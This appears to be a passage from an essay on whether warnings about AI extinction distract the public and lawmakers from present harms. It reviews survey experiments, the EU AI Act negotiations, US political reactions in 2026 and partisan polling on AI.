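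Unlike polls, experiments can show whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about other harms, because they control what participants hear. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

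The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening human existence. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening texts in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

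Participants who read about extinction became slightly more worried about it. Their rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

Their concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, reading about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which these participants expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale. After correction, that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points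 in the other direction, which could easily have been chance. In that experiment, every group also rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of repeated warnings, since participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same session. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another.

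The experiments did not test mixed messages either. Hoes and Gilardi varied the topic of the headlines but not who issued the warning. Researchers could measure the discount in the calculation above by giving everyone the same warning but attributing it to a university scientist for some readers and to a company about to sell shares for others. If the company's version changed fewer minds, the difference would show how much its motive reduced its credibility.

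### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

The distraction argument reached a wide audience in June 2023, when the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from several such articles. They find that critics attribute four effects to talk of extinction:

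- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
- it lets companies frame the public debate around future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

A further premise is that these effects together distract people from the harm AI does now. At least one of the paper's seven contributors has an institutional stake in the answer, because Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

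The claim about investment is weak. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that the success of ChatGPT explains both the increase in funding and the fear. Investment could also pay for work on present harms.

The claim about executives is partly right, because they do have unusual influence over AI policy. But tobacco and energy executives had similar influence while playing down danger, so talk of extinction can't be the main cause of AI executives' influence. The part about self-regulation is also out of date. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman were asking for compulsory rules, although critics doubt that they would accept strict ones.

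Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing when they doubt that companies frame the debate around the future. Their main example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But Pichai was responding to a scandal already in the newspapers. Companies choose their subjects more freely in essays and speeches, and their warnings there in 2026 focused on loss of control and misuse.

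Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks this focus on existential risk is convenient for the companies. She told the Associated Press that "once again we're talking about existential risk" while other serious dangers got less attention, ABC News reported. Her example was the military use of AI, which already helps to kill people. Environmental damage and mass surveillance are also more awkward subjects for the companies because they involve their data centres and customers. Shoker's argument explains why a company would want to change the subject, but it doesn't show whether the public and lawmakers shift their attention too.

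On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. The evidence looks more mixed now, because California and New York have since passed laws on catastrophic risk, though these did not replace the laws on deepfakes.

The final premise requires attention to be scarce. A person can worry about extinction and job losses at the same time, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did, but a legislative committee has a fixed number of days. Suppose it can hold 20 hearings a year on technology and spends eight of them on systems escaping human control, leaving 12 for discrimination, surveillance and everything else. If alarm about extinction persuades the legislature to hold 30 hearings, and it still spends eight on loss of control, the other subjects get 22, more than they had before. The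 distraction argument is right in the first case and wrong in the second, and an experiment with headlines can't show which is more common.

The evidence on institutions is thinner than the evidence on individuals. Swoboda and colleagues cite steady or rising internet searches about AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that study it. These trends rule out a collapse in attention to present harms, but those harms might have received more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would be to count the hearings, bills, staff and enforcement cases devoted to present harms and to extinction over several years, and compare places where extinction became a political issue with places where it didn't.

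Warnings about extinction do not seem to have distracted American politics from AI's more immediate harms. In 2026, more than three years after the extinction statement, much of the backlash against AI was still about jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, according to Axios. Senator Bernie Sanders had acted on both kinds of concern, proposing a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence.

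Governments and companies can still face trade-offs in how they spend a safety budget. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and offensive material from training data. This could make today's models fairer but may do nothing to keep a superintelligent system under control. A regulator that requires work on either problem may have less money to check work on the other.

### Did extinction talk weaken the EU's AI Act?

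Nicolas Kayser-Bril gives the most specific example of an institution being distracted. He claims that executives' warnings led Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to push for a weaker AI Act, and he points to her September 2023 speech, which repeated the language of the extinction statement.

Kayser-Bril's claim holds only if the warnings changed what the Commission wanted and that change weakened the rules on present harms. He shows that von der Leyen borrowed the companies' wording, which is fair evidence that they influenced her speech. He does not say which provisions she tried to weaken or connect them to extinction.

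If developers raised the subject of catastrophe to escape regulation, they still ended up with more obligations under the EU's AI Act than the European Commission had first proposed. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring. During the negotiations, legislators kept the rules on hiring and other high-risk uses and added duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

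In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses. This was more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and the Commission presented the delay as a way to simplify regulation and help European businesses compete. Ordinary lobbying about costs could explain the delay, even if the warnings about extinction had no effect. OpenAI was already lobbying for lighter treatment in 2022, before the warnings that Kayser-Bril describes.

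### From the Senate hearing to the "HOAX"

An exchange in the US Senate in May 2023 shows how a developer can leave a lawmaker with the wrong idea. Senator Richard Blumenthal, chairing the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 sentence calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman had meant extinction, but he replied by discussing jobs. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement, which gave anyone who had followed both events good reason to wonder what he was afraid of.

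By the end of 2023, officials had discussed AI's possible threat to human existence in the White House and Downing Street, and Britain had held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. But a House of Lords committee decided that fears about human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts. The committee thought catastrophic risks were less likely but did not rule them out.

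American politicians reacted most strongly in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios reported that his post got more than 110 million views within about a day.

| Official | Reaction in September 2026 | Main point of disagreement or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Murphy, Democratic senator | Companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first" | The companies' conduct |
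| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | The risks were "dangerous and frightening" and guardrails were needed | None about the danger |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | "We can't pause", because China won't | Priorities |
| Alex Bores, New York legislator | Technology companies say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite | Motive |
| David Sacks, adviser to President Trump | Calls for a slowdown were fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Motive and danger |
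| President Trump | Talk of risks to humanity was a "HOAX" designed to help China | Danger and motive |

Only some of these reactions involve confusion that developers may have caused. Bores pointed to a specific contradiction in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, writing that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A lawmaker who hears a chief executive ask for regulation and then meets the company's lobbyists has to guess which of them represents the company's position.

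Sacks and Trump go further than the mixed messages justify. A listener who thinks Anthropic is advertising should give its warnings little weight, but would need other evidence to call the danger a hoax. Some of the people who gave warnings had no company to promote, and the break-ins had already happened. The administration also acted more cautiously than it spoke. It was still evaluating some companies' models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that began under President Biden in 2023.

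Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". His objection does not depend on whether the companies are sincere. An official could accept everything Amodei says about loss of control and still oppose a slowdown for this reason. An official who thought Amodei was exaggerating could also support safety tests because they cost little.

In dismissing the danger, Trump also reversed the position the United States had taken under his predecessor. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the country had joined Britain, China and 25 others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

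A government can believe the companies' warnings and still leave the companies largely unregulated. Shortly before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, repeated the language of the extinction statement but said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI.

### Disagreements that developers did not cause

Economic interests explain why Murphy, Bessent and Trump responded so differently better than the companies' words do, since all three had heard the same warnings. AI has been a major source of recent American economic growth, and Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

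American voters also disagree by party about the goals of AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely to call economic growth and competition with China highly important, and Democrats were more likely to say the same of the environment. Large majorities of both parties wanted to protect workers and keep AI under human control. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

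Some of these party differences are recent. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures had reversed, to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). If contradictory messages had simply confused the public, confidence would probably have fallen in both parties. The reversal looks more like ordinary partisanship. A Republican president who supports the industry took office between the two surveys, and people often judge a technology partly by who promotes it.

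Fear of extinction has followed a similar pattern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. Three years later, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups had heard more warnings from the same executives, but only the liberals had become more worried.

Scientists disagree too, which would leave careful readers uncertain even if the companies said nothing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This doesn't prove that learning about safety changes minds, because people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about it. Safety researchers may still take the pattern as a sign that their critics haven't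 studied the problem.

Differences between survey questions add to the apparent disagreement. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey by the research programme Responsible AI UK in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. A larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems, and many more worried about how people would use AI. In other surveys, the typical machine learning researcher has put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. A researcher could honestly give both answers, since someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

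Personal experience is another source of doubt. Axios describes a manager who uses AI to search for information and write better emails, and a scientist at Anthropic who works with stronger models every day and finds some of their behavior alarming. The manager may find talk of extinction absurd without having noticed any contradiction in the companies' statements. Developers could reduce this doubt by letting outsiders test new models and publish their findings, but another essay from a chief executive probably won't help much.

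Even clear, trusted warnings might not lead to a law. Most Americans already want independent safety standards, and 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they wanted strict regulation. But if only 6% of voters rank AI among their two most important issues, a legislator who does nothing about it risks little at the next election.
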